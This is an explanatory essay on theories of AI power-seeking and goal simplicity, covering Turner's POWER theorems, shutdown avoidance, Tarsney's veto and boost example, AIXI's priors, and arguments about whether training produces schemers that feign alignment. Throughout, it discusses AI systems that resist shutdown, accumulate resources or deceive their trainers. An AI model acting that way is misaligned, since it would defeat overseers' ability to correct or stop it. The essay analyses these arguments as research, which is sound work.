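Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a cellar, which it can never leave. The right door leads to a landing, from which it can enter a kitchen, a study or an attic, and it can never leave those either. A goal gives each place a reward between 0 and 1, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. If the robot hardly discounts the future, its brief time in the hall and on the landing makes almost no difference, and it should head for whichever of the four final rooms has the highest reward.

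If we know nothing about the robot's goal, we might draw each room's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of goals favour the right door. The highest of $k$ such draws averages $k/(k+1)$, so the best of the three rooms behind the right door gives an average reward of 3/4 per step, compared with 1/2 in the cellar.

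Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build a definition of power on this kind of average. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total that the best policy earns from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1. From the landing, the robot earns the best of three rewards at every later step, so the landing has a POWER of 3/4. The cellar has a POWER of 1/2.

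The discount affects which door the robot chooses, but it changes neither figure. A robot that cares only about the next step compares the landing with the cellar, and half of all goals favour the landing while the other half favour the cellar.

Goals also differ in how much they gain from the extra rooms. For the three quarters of goals that favour the right door, going right yields an average of 0.4 more per step than going left. For the quarter that favour the cellar, it yields an average of 0.2 less.

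### Swapping the rewards

POWER depends on which goals we average over. If every goal we considered rewarded only the cellar, the cellar would have the most POWER in the house. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whatever goals we start with.

A goal might give a reward of 10 to the cellar, 5 to the kitchen, 2 to the study and 0 to the attic. These four rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and the resulting goals form the original goal's *orbit*, as they would for any other goal. (Strictly, the orbit also reshuffles the rewards of the hall and the landing, but these hardly matter here.) The cellar has the 10 in six of the 24 goals, and another room has it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call an action better for *most* goals if, in every orbit, it is better for at least as many goals as the alternative is.

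The proofs of such results work by pairing goals. If a goal favours the cellar, swapping the cellar's reward with the kitchen's produces a goal that favours the right door. Different goals remain different after the swap, so goals that favour the cellar can't be in the majority. The same reasoning works in many other worlds, provided that the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, with the states relabelled.

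A switched-off machine stays off. If an agent could instead settle permanently in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is better under most goals, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, dodging the ghost is better under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Even so, the action that leads to more POWER isn't always better for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can take a road north to a place with access to three final states, or a road north-east to a place with access to only two of those three. The first place has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has a POWER of 2/3. But the north road is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two shared states, so going north-east is better for two thirds of goals.

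### What the theorems assume about difficulty

The swapping argument assumes that an agent can be given any reward function and will follow the best policy for it. It also assumes that finding this policy takes no computation and keeping the goal takes no effort, so all goals are equally easy to optimise and to hold. A theorem with these assumptions can show that goals differ in which states help achieve them and in how much an agent gains from having more states to choose from, but it can't show that some goals are harder to optimise or to hold.

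Turner and colleagues discuss limited agents in an appendix, using a world with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half the opening actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. A perfect agent has more POWER on the right because it can reach three final states there instead of two. A real agent that learned by trying actions would never find the two rare ones, so it would have more choice on the left.

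They then redefine POWER in terms of the policies an agent actually knows. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random in this world averages 1/2, one that can find three of the final states averages 3/4, and one that can find all five averages 5/6. A limited agent can therefore gain power by getting better at planning, without acquiring anything else. The revised definition also allows an agent to know good policies for some goals and bad ones for others, although the appendix has no example of such an agent.

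Suppose goals in the robot's house did differ in difficulty because the attic door opened only for a file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros, which is intractable to find. A robot that likes the attic best couldn't get in, just as a robot hired to reach the attic couldn't, so it would have to settle for its second choice. The share of goals that favour the cellar would rise from a quarter to a third. This weakens the case for the right door, but most goals would still favour it.

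Difficulty can also make options less valuable. If a robot couldn't work out which of the three upstairs rooms suited it best and picked one at random, it would average 1/2 there, the same as in the cellar. The extra 1/4 comes entirely from choosing the best room, which may take a lot of computation if the goal is hard to optimise. An agent with such a goal has less reason to collect options than an agent with an easy goal, unless it can also get the computing power to compare them.

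### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument requires only that an agent's decision-making be *retargetable*, not optimal. Decision-making is retargetable if swapping the rewards can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. This is true of an agent that tries actions at random for a while, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best one it found, but not of an agent that always goes left, since its choice doesn't depend on the rewards.

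The theorems also show that if $n$ different swaps can each redirect an agent from the cellar, and they never produce the same goal twice, then at least $n$ times as many goals in each orbit favour the right door as favour the cellar. The robot's house has three such swaps, one for each room upstairs.

Retargetability depends on competence, as Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room. No change to the rewards could make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable towards the rest of the temple. A more competent algorithm might be able to explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, which contain a sword. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping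 the two values will make it leave.

In this case a goal's difficulty does affect what the theorem implies, because DQN can't achieve any goal that requires the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and if they are right, many differences between goals will shrink as agents improve. But no agent could open a locked attic just by exploring better.

Another objection to the original theorem is that nobody gives an AI system a random goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In one of their examples, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to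 the end.

In their theorem, the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it receives the reward for that state once. If it carries on, it can reach $n$ other states that it could keep revisiting, and with little discounting, repeated visits yield more reward than a single one. Shutdown is therefore the best choice only if its reward exceeds that of each of the $n$ states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any one of those states gives a goal that favours carrying on, and the new goal fits the training equally well because the agent saw neither state in training. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when $n = 9$.

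Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with training, and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation. Their result depends mostly on the last two assumptions. A network may be far more likely to learn some compatible goals than others, and an agent that could return to familiar states might have learned good reasons to return to or avoid them.

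### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power is valuable to have with the claim that it is worth pursuing. Power may be valuable and still not be worth pursuing, given the drawbacks of pursuing it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to earn it, because the money isn't worth the time. An agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop on the way to develop advanced technology. Even having more options has a drawback, since the agent has to deliberate about them.

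Unlike the robot in the hall, which cares only about places, Gallow's agents can care about everything that happens, including the route they take. An agent that values calculating digits of π might therefore object to any interruption, even to seize more computers. Gallow assigns each complete history a random value, independently of the others, and proves that for any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With $n$ plans, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being the best, or at least 12.5 per cent if there are four.

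This result is compatible with the robot's three quarters. The robot has four complete plans, one for each final room. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans, but three of the four begin with the right door. Gallow accepts this effect and finds that random desires favour acts that lead to more choices later. They also create some bias towards keeping the agent's desires unchanged and leaving less to chance.

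However, having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. Suppose an agent can stop immediately or play up to three rounds, with the option to stop after any round it survives. Three of its four plans begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent will probably play.

Gallow's result depends on the assumption that an agent values each history independently. Under this assumption, we could not infer how much an agent values a history with a million and one paperclips from how much it values one with a million. The assumption is questionable because most goals that we would recognise as goals give similar values to similar histories. An agent that wants paperclips values almost every history with many paperclips, and more steel helps with nearly all of them.

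In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow without using a distribution over goals. Suppose an agent regards its goal as settled, needs time to achieve it, and doesn't think human oversight will correct any of its mistakes. The possibility that people will override it can then only lower its expected success, so it has some reason to make an override less likely. Clark concedes that this argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, which isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

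### Easy to please and hard to please

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that add up rewards step by step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops this assumption and allows any utility function over final outcomes. An agent's position is then the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, every agent prefers it except those that value all outcomes equally. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to doing this, though only with considerable idealisation. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney assumes that holding a goal uses no resources, since the agents are certain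 that their utilities won't change.

Most real choices are between positions that each offer some possibilities the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence over a lottery. With ten possible outcomes, an agent with a *veto* can rule out one, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. An agent with a *boost* can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

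| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto so it can prevent the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants the boost. We can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agents' goals, so "most agents want power" doesn't predict what either will do.

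Tarsney's own reply is that this matters less the more power an agent could gain. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If an AI system has a realistic chance of getting that much power, the disagreement between easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents hardly matters. In a world of many competing agents, where none has such a chance, we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

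### Counting sheep

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting goals at all. A decent person who meets an old lady could help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would make a crime the best option, but that doesn't mean the person was likely to turn out a criminal or is merely lucky to prefer helping. Similarly, if an AI system has learned from reasonably good training, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of shuffled goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

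Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. In the robot's house, this would be like replacing the cellar with ten rooms, each with its own flock. Ten of the thirteen final rooms would then be behind the left door, and about 77 per cent of goals would favour that door. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat the flocks as much the same, the number of states is not good evidence of how it would behave.

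Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that some goals in an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, although they may fail. But entering Dreamland is the better choice for most goals only if the agent has to enter it now or never. Normally an agent that stays awake can go to sleep later, so staying awake offers everything that Dreamland offers and more. This is Tarsney's simplest kind of power, and it doesn't depend on how many flocks we count.

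A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent with some reason to seek power may not seek enough of it to harm anyone. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. The theorems compare options but don't establish what an agent would sacrifice for the better one, which depends on its goal.

### What different goals would risk for power

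Suppose an agent can attempt something that will multiply its resources by a thousand if it succeeds and leave it with nothing if it fails. Let $u_0$ be what it can expect by its own standard if it doesn't try, and $u_1$ what it can expect if it succeeds, both measured from the outcome of failure. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability of failure is less than

$$1-\frac{u_0}{u_1}.$$

The table shows how this applies to an easy goal, paperclips, and the two versions of the hash goal from earlier, each with one year's work on the same machine.

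| Goal | Without trying | After success | Highest acceptable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one quart of milk today | 99.9% chance | at most 100% | 0.1% |
| As many leading zeros as possible | 65 zeros | 75 zeros | about 13% |
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 million clips | 1 billion clips | 99.9% |
| A hash of all zeros | chance of $10^{-135}$ | chance of $10^{-132}$ | 99.9% |

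So whether an intractable goal makes an agent strongly want more computing power depends on how the agent's utility grows with its resources. The agent that wants leading zeros would not make the attempt if the chance of failure were one in five. The agent that wants a hash of all zeros would go ahead even if failure were 99 per cent likely, although success would still leave it with practically no chance of ever finding such a hash.

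Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The all-zero hash shows why. If an agent promotes its goal whenever it makes success more probable, then buying another warehouse of chips promotes the all-zero hash goal, even though the purchase achieves nothing in everyday terms.

Other hard goals give an agent almost no reason to seek computing power. An agent that wants a short delivery route has little to gain from more computing once it has a nearly perfect one. If an agent wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, nothing it could acquire would help, so every outcome it could bring about is equally bad. It is, in effect, one of the indifferent agents that Tarsney leaves out.

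An agent may also want computing power because it doesn't know how hard its goal is. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet into computers. The machine couldn't know in advance how much computation a proof would take, so having more computing power would look safer than having less.

Goals that gain little from power include those that are almost certain to succeed anyway, those with very short deadlines, and those that no resource can advance. Agents with such goals needn't be less intelligent, and they may do better by their own standards than agents with more ambitious goals. But they have little reason to acquire computers or improve their own thinking. Among agents that can improve themselves, the most capable may therefore tend to have goals that benefit greatly from power. Some writers think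 competition would go further and favour agents that value power for its own sake. Intelligence and goals would then be correlated, but because the other agents had little reason to become more capable. Designers could still build a highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk.

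## How long a goal takes to describe, and simplicity priors

"Deliver a quart of milk" is five words long, while a complete account of what one person cares about might take many books. A goal that takes long to describe might burden the agent that has it. Such goals might also be so rare that a search for intelligent machines would almost never find an agent with any particular one.

### Measuring length

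The length of a description in words depends on what the reader already knows, so theorists measure the length of programs instead. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written $K$, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. We can measure a goal's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes its utility function.

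The result depends on the programming language. A program written for one language will run in another if you put a translator in front of it, so changing the language changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. This is the *invariance theorem*. Theorists often ignore this constant, but it can be large. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, changing the language can easily reverse which of two goals is shorter when their lengths differ by 200 bits. For any one goal, you could even design a language in which its program is a single bit. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will deceive their trainers to gain power, says it isn't clear when we can safely ignore the constant.

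A *simplicity prior* gives each string a weight of $2^{-K}$, so every extra bit of description length halves the weight. One way to justify this is to imagine writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. You would produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

### Adding a goal to a mind

Strong orthogonality has a natural reading in these terms, which some of its critics use:

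$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant covers whatever code connects the two parts. Suppose the intelligence takes a billion bits to describe, and one goal takes 1,000 bits more than another. The longer goal adds only about a millionth to the agent's total length. But a simplicity prior gives the agent with the longer goal $2^{1000}$ times less weight, a factor of about $10^{301}$.

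The agent needs the 125 bytes to store the longer goal, so they are the figure that matters for strong orthogonality. The factor of $10^{301}$ is how much more rarely we would find this agent if we wrote programs by tossing coins. That could matter a great deal to someone searching for agents, but the orthogonality thesis is only that the agent is possible. The alien test leads to the same conclusion, since anyone the alien hires has to know what the alien is paying for and needs the same 125 bytes to store it.

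The sum is really an upper limit. If a mind has a place for a goal, you can join the two programs together, so the shortest program for the whole agent can't be much longer than the sum of its parts. It can be much shorter if the mind and the goal share structure. Suppose an agent wants to win at chess, and it takes 5,000 bits to write out the rules from scratch. A mind that has read widely already contains those rules as part of its knowledge of human games. If it has about a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out the right one, and the goal adds 20 bits to the agent instead of 5,000. The exact formula, up to a small error, is

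$$K(\text{mind and goal}) = K(\text{mind}) + K(\text{goal} \mid \text{mind}),$$

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the goal when it can consult the shortest program for the mind.

Supporters of the obliqueness thesis are right that the approximate equation fails. It fails because some goals add less than their own length to the total description, and no goal adds more than its own length plus the constant. Supporters conclude that strong orthogonality is false, because some minds and goals go together more naturally than others. But Yudkowsky's claim was that there is no *extra* difficulty in pursuing a goal, and a shorter description for chess doesn't make anything harder for an agent that wants something else.

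### Long goals and hard goals

A goal's length tells us very little about how hard it is to achieve. All four combinations are possible:

| | Easy to achieve | Intractable or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Paint a million tiles white | Find a file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros, or work out which programs eventually stop |
| Long | Paint a million tiles in the colours listed in a random table | Find a million files whose hashes match a random list |

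With 16 colours, each entry in the table takes 4 bits, so the colour goal is about 4 million bits long and almost certainly has no shorter description. Its prior weight is around $2^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. Yet the table takes up only 500 kilobytes, and the agent just has to look up each tile's colour and paint it.

The SHA-512 function probably fits in a few thousand bits, so the hash goal is roughly a thousand times shorter to describe than the colour goal, yet it is hopeless to pursue. The list of a million target hashes takes 512 million bits, or 64 megabytes, and each target is about as hard to hit as a string of zeros.

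Working out which programs stop is harder still. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it for programs of every length. Suppose an agent only wants to sort the programs of up to 100 bits into those that eventually stop and those that run forever. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ of these programs, but the agent could sort them all if it knew how many stop, a number that fits in 101 bits. It could run every program side by side until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never would. But no program can calculate this number for every length limit, and the wait could be unimaginably long. A goal can therefore need very little information and still be impossible for any computer to achieve.

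Length does become a burden in extreme cases, such as Armstrong's five-planet goal.

### Instructions in an envelope

Part of a goal's description can be stored outside the agent. Suppose the table of colours is in an envelope on a desk, and the agent's goal is to follow the instructions in the envelope. If the agent can already read and recognise envelopes, this goal might take 300 bits to describe instead of 4 million. The rest of the information is on the desk, and the agent has to go and read it.

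An agent with the table in its memory and an agent with the envelope goal would paint the same floor. They would behave differently only if something happened to the letter. If it burned before anyone read it, the second agent would not know what to paint. And if the goal is to follow whatever instructions the envelope contains, the agent can achieve it at once by swapping the letter for a blank sheet. Changing the goal to following the instructions that were in the envelope at noon on a certain day removes this shortcut, but takes a few more bits to describe.

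*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) is a talk about what kinds of AI system training might produce. In it, Hubinger uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, to illustrate the difference between copying a goal and pointing to it. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says, and he studies it to find out what that is. Hubinger thinks there is essentially only one way to be Christ but several ways to be Luther, because people can point to the Bible in different ways.

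The difference matters most for human values. Yudkowsky argues that these have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning they can't be reduced to a simple formula. If designers left out one part, such as our dislike of endless repetition, a powerful AI might fill the future with copies of a single pleasant moment. The human genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, so the complexity of our inborn values is roughly limited to that amount plus a description of the chemistry that turns genes into brains. Upbringing and culture add further complexity.

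All of this would fit on a memory stick, so the complexity of human values needn't slow down an agent that has them. It is a problem for designers, who don't know which 775 megabytes to write. If a mind had already learned a great deal about people, its goal could instead be specified by a pointer to what they want, perhaps in a few dozen bits. But the pointer has the same weakness as the envelope, because an agent whose goal is for people to get whatever they want could succeed by changing what they want.

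### AIXI

*AIXI*, the best-known general theory of intelligence, uses a simplicity prior. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates it. It drops the environments that its observations contradict, then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

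AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes, so each possible environment has its own rule for giving rewards, and the definition of AIXI contains no particular goal. The same formula describes an agent rewarded for paperclips and one rewarded for hashes, as long as the reward is computable. Arbital treats formulas like this as evidence for orthogonality. Anyone who thinks that all intelligent agents must end up with kind goals has to explain why that would become true only when we limit computing power to a realistic amount.

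AIXI is a limited example. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's own survey, calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because no computer can run it exactly. Arbital points out that even a version with limited time and memory can care only about its own sense data. It could want a high reward signal, but it would be difficult to make it want diamonds to exist. This restriction comes from AIXI's design and doesn't apply to every possible agent.

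Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. A policy $\pi$ scores

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted reward that it can expect in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score. But $K$ depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language can make AIXI almost as bad as possible.

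One of their examples is the *dogmatic prior*. For any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is a possible world that looks exactly like the normal one while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. We can choose a language in which this world has such a short program that AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure it lives there. While AIXI follows the policy, everything it sees fits both worlds equally well, so it stays 99 per cent sure. It therefore expects deviating to earn at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward. If it expects even slightly more from doing nothing, it will do nothing.

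By Leike and Hutter's formula, changing the language adds at most 7 bits to the length of any program from the original one. When the goal is to predict a string of bits, that is enough to make AIXI copy a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The change matters little to an agent that only makes predictions, because its total number of errors can grow only slightly.

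In another example, AIXI's goal depends only on its first $m$ steps. The new language in effect scrambles the agent's controls at random, so every sequence of actions seems equally likely to lead to any given result. AIXI then has no reason to prefer one action over another. If $m$ is 100, the translator needs to be only 100 bits long.

Leike writes in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. We could insist on a language with a short translator to and from some standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard. Making the agent explore more helps, for instance by having it act on a randomly drawn hypothesis, a method that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions. But Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly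 or dangerous.

AIXI goes from the best possible agent to nearly the worst in these examples because its starting beliefs change, while its reward rule can stay the same. Its failures therefore don't show that any goal is hard to combine with intelligence. The examples also show that simplicity depends on the language chosen to describe things, which is a problem for arguments that a search for capable minds will find the simplest goals.

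### Counting goals

AI developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, not by generating programs at random. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers, or *parameters*, in whatever direction improves its score. Networks with different goals can get the same score. Which of them training finds depends on its *inductive biases*, the factors that lead training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

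Hubinger worries about *schemers*, AI systems that do well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. During training they behave exactly like systems that want what their trainers want. Carlsmith sets out an argument that schemers are the likelier result:

1. To do well in training, a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its trainers reward.
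2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it gain power to pursue that goal later.
3. Among the systems that do well, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

*Counting arguments* like this are common in AI safety. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives another example, in which only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent AI probably won't have one of them.

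Carlsmith himself doubts the last step. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't infer where he ate from the number of restaurants. Training can also find a non-schemer even when non-schemers are very rare. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to find a non-schemer, and a large training run may have a million. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it.

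### Belrose and Pope's objections

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) also dispute the last step. They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network sees only 992 worked examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers for almost every other pair. If the counting argument were sound, the network would memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition. In practice, networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

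Training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data while doing no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks had parameters close to those of networks that generalized well, but ordinary training still didn't find them.

Several readers replied that the example counts the wrong things, because a simplicity prior weights a function by the total weight of the programs that compute it. Suppose a program for addition takes 500 bits, giving it a weight of $2^{-500}$. A program that fills in the whole table of sums at random has to match all 992 examples by luck. The chance of each match is one in 19,999, or about $2^{-14.3}$, so all the random tables that fit the examples have a combined weight of about $2^{-14{,}173}$, however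 many of them there are. The addition program outweighs them by a factor of more than $2^{13{,}600}$. A function that adds correctly with one simple exception has a weight much closer to that of addition, but still lower, because the exception takes extra bits to describe.

So a count of weighted programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, but its prediction about schemers is less clear. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, suggests imagining a program that contains the words "The goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. The combined weight of all these goals depends only on the part of the program they share, so the length of each goal doesn't matter.

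Suppose a system already understands what its trainers want, and pointing to that takes 20 bits. If scheming requires no extra machinery, the random goals together have $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight of the intended one. If scheming requires 50 extra bits, the intended goal has about a billion times the weight of the random goals together. Nobody knows the real numbers. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning that schemers need could well make them more complex, while Byrnes argues that a powerful AI would be able to plan and deceive anyway, so those bits would already be there. Many strings of random bits wouldn't describe a goal that power could help with, which reduces the schemers' share.

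Belrose and Pope also object more generally to the step from numbers to probabilities, because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the faces of a die because dice are made to land on each face equally often. It fails if we apply it to every position in which a die could come to rest, since dice hardly ever end up balanced on a corner. It also gives every event a probability of 50 per cent if the only possibilities we consider are that the event happens or that it doesn't.

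A simplicity prior still has some of this problem. It treats each bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1, but someone has to choose the programming language, and Leike and Hutter's examples show how much that choice can matter. Belrose and Pope add that neural networks look nothing like a search through all possible programs.

They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since people could once have argued that there were many ways for a network to memorise its data. This is less convincing, because it was reasonable to take that possibility seriously before anyone had tested large networks, and evidence about memorising then changed people's minds. To dismiss schemers in the same way, we would need evidence that whatever steers training away from memorising also steers it away from scheming.

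### Whether there are goals to count

The argument's first two premises assume that an AI system has a definite goal, separate from the rest of its mind. Hubinger's analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, adds together the complexities of a system's world model, planning method and goal, and varies only the goal, which is again the additive reading of strong orthogonality.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces systems that could work equally well with any goal. Such a system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. They cite Beren Millidge, who argues that this flexibility takes a lot of resources and that we shouldn't expect it by default. Belrose and Pope see talk of goals as a way of summarising patterns of behaviour. There may be no answer to whether a frog really wants flies or small black dots,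 and frogs could evolve without one because they only had to catch enough flies.

Even a system with an explicit objective inside it may not pursue that objective the way we would expect. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considers more and more plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks in the rating, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating on anyone. It won't start blackmailing administrators to cancel operations.

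This is a good objection to counting goals as if they were interchangeable parts, but it is weaker when applied to very capable general agents. A person who books a flight because she wants to visit New York has an explicit goal that explains what she does. If AI systems come to plan like that, it will make sense to ask which goals they are likely to have, even if no separate part of their minds holds a goal.

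### What simplicity would buy

Some writers base the argument on the simplicity of goals instead of their number. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one, while a non-schemer must have the goal its trainers reward, which may be complicated. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why training might favour the simpler goal, which correspond to the two penalties for 1,000 extra bits.

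Training might favour a simpler goal because it leaves more parameters free for other work, which could improve the system's score. At 16 bits per parameter, saving 1,000 bits frees about 63 parameters, in a network that may have a trillion. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing account of why simplicity would matter, but is inclined to think the effect would be negligible, except perhaps early in training, when a network has fewer useful structures. Training might also favour simplicity for its own sake, as a simplicity prior does, in which case 1,000 bits could matter enormously.

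The saving may be much smaller than 1,000 bits, though. Hubinger assumes that a system in sufficiently demanding training will come to understand exactly what its trainers want. If so, even a complicated goal needs only a pointer to that understanding, and a schemer can't save more than the pointer's length. Schemers also need time to work out when to cooperate and when to rebel. A simplicity prior doesn't count running time, but Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs what schemers gain from simpler goals.

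Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", then the claim that training favours simple goals means only that it favours likely ones. Carlsmith makes the same point and calls this "trivial simplicity". Belrose and Pope also offer another parallel argument, that a network could memorise its examples and answer 0 to everything else, which they say is simpler than learning to add. This parallel fails because storing the 992 answers takes more than 14,000 bits, far more than a program for addition.

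Belrose and Pope put the chance that schemers will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their better evidence concerns networks themselves. For example, they argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Settling the matter requires measuring which functions are simple for real networks, since we can't determine that by choosing a programming language.

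## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Nobody may know how to write down a complicated goal, even if it would fit on a memory stick. Designers could instead use *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine works out what people want by watching them. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function, whereas the inverse version infers the reward function from somebody's policy. If some goals are easier to infer from behaviour than others, they will be easier to give to a machine, whether or not they are easier to pursue.

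### Planners and rewards

What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

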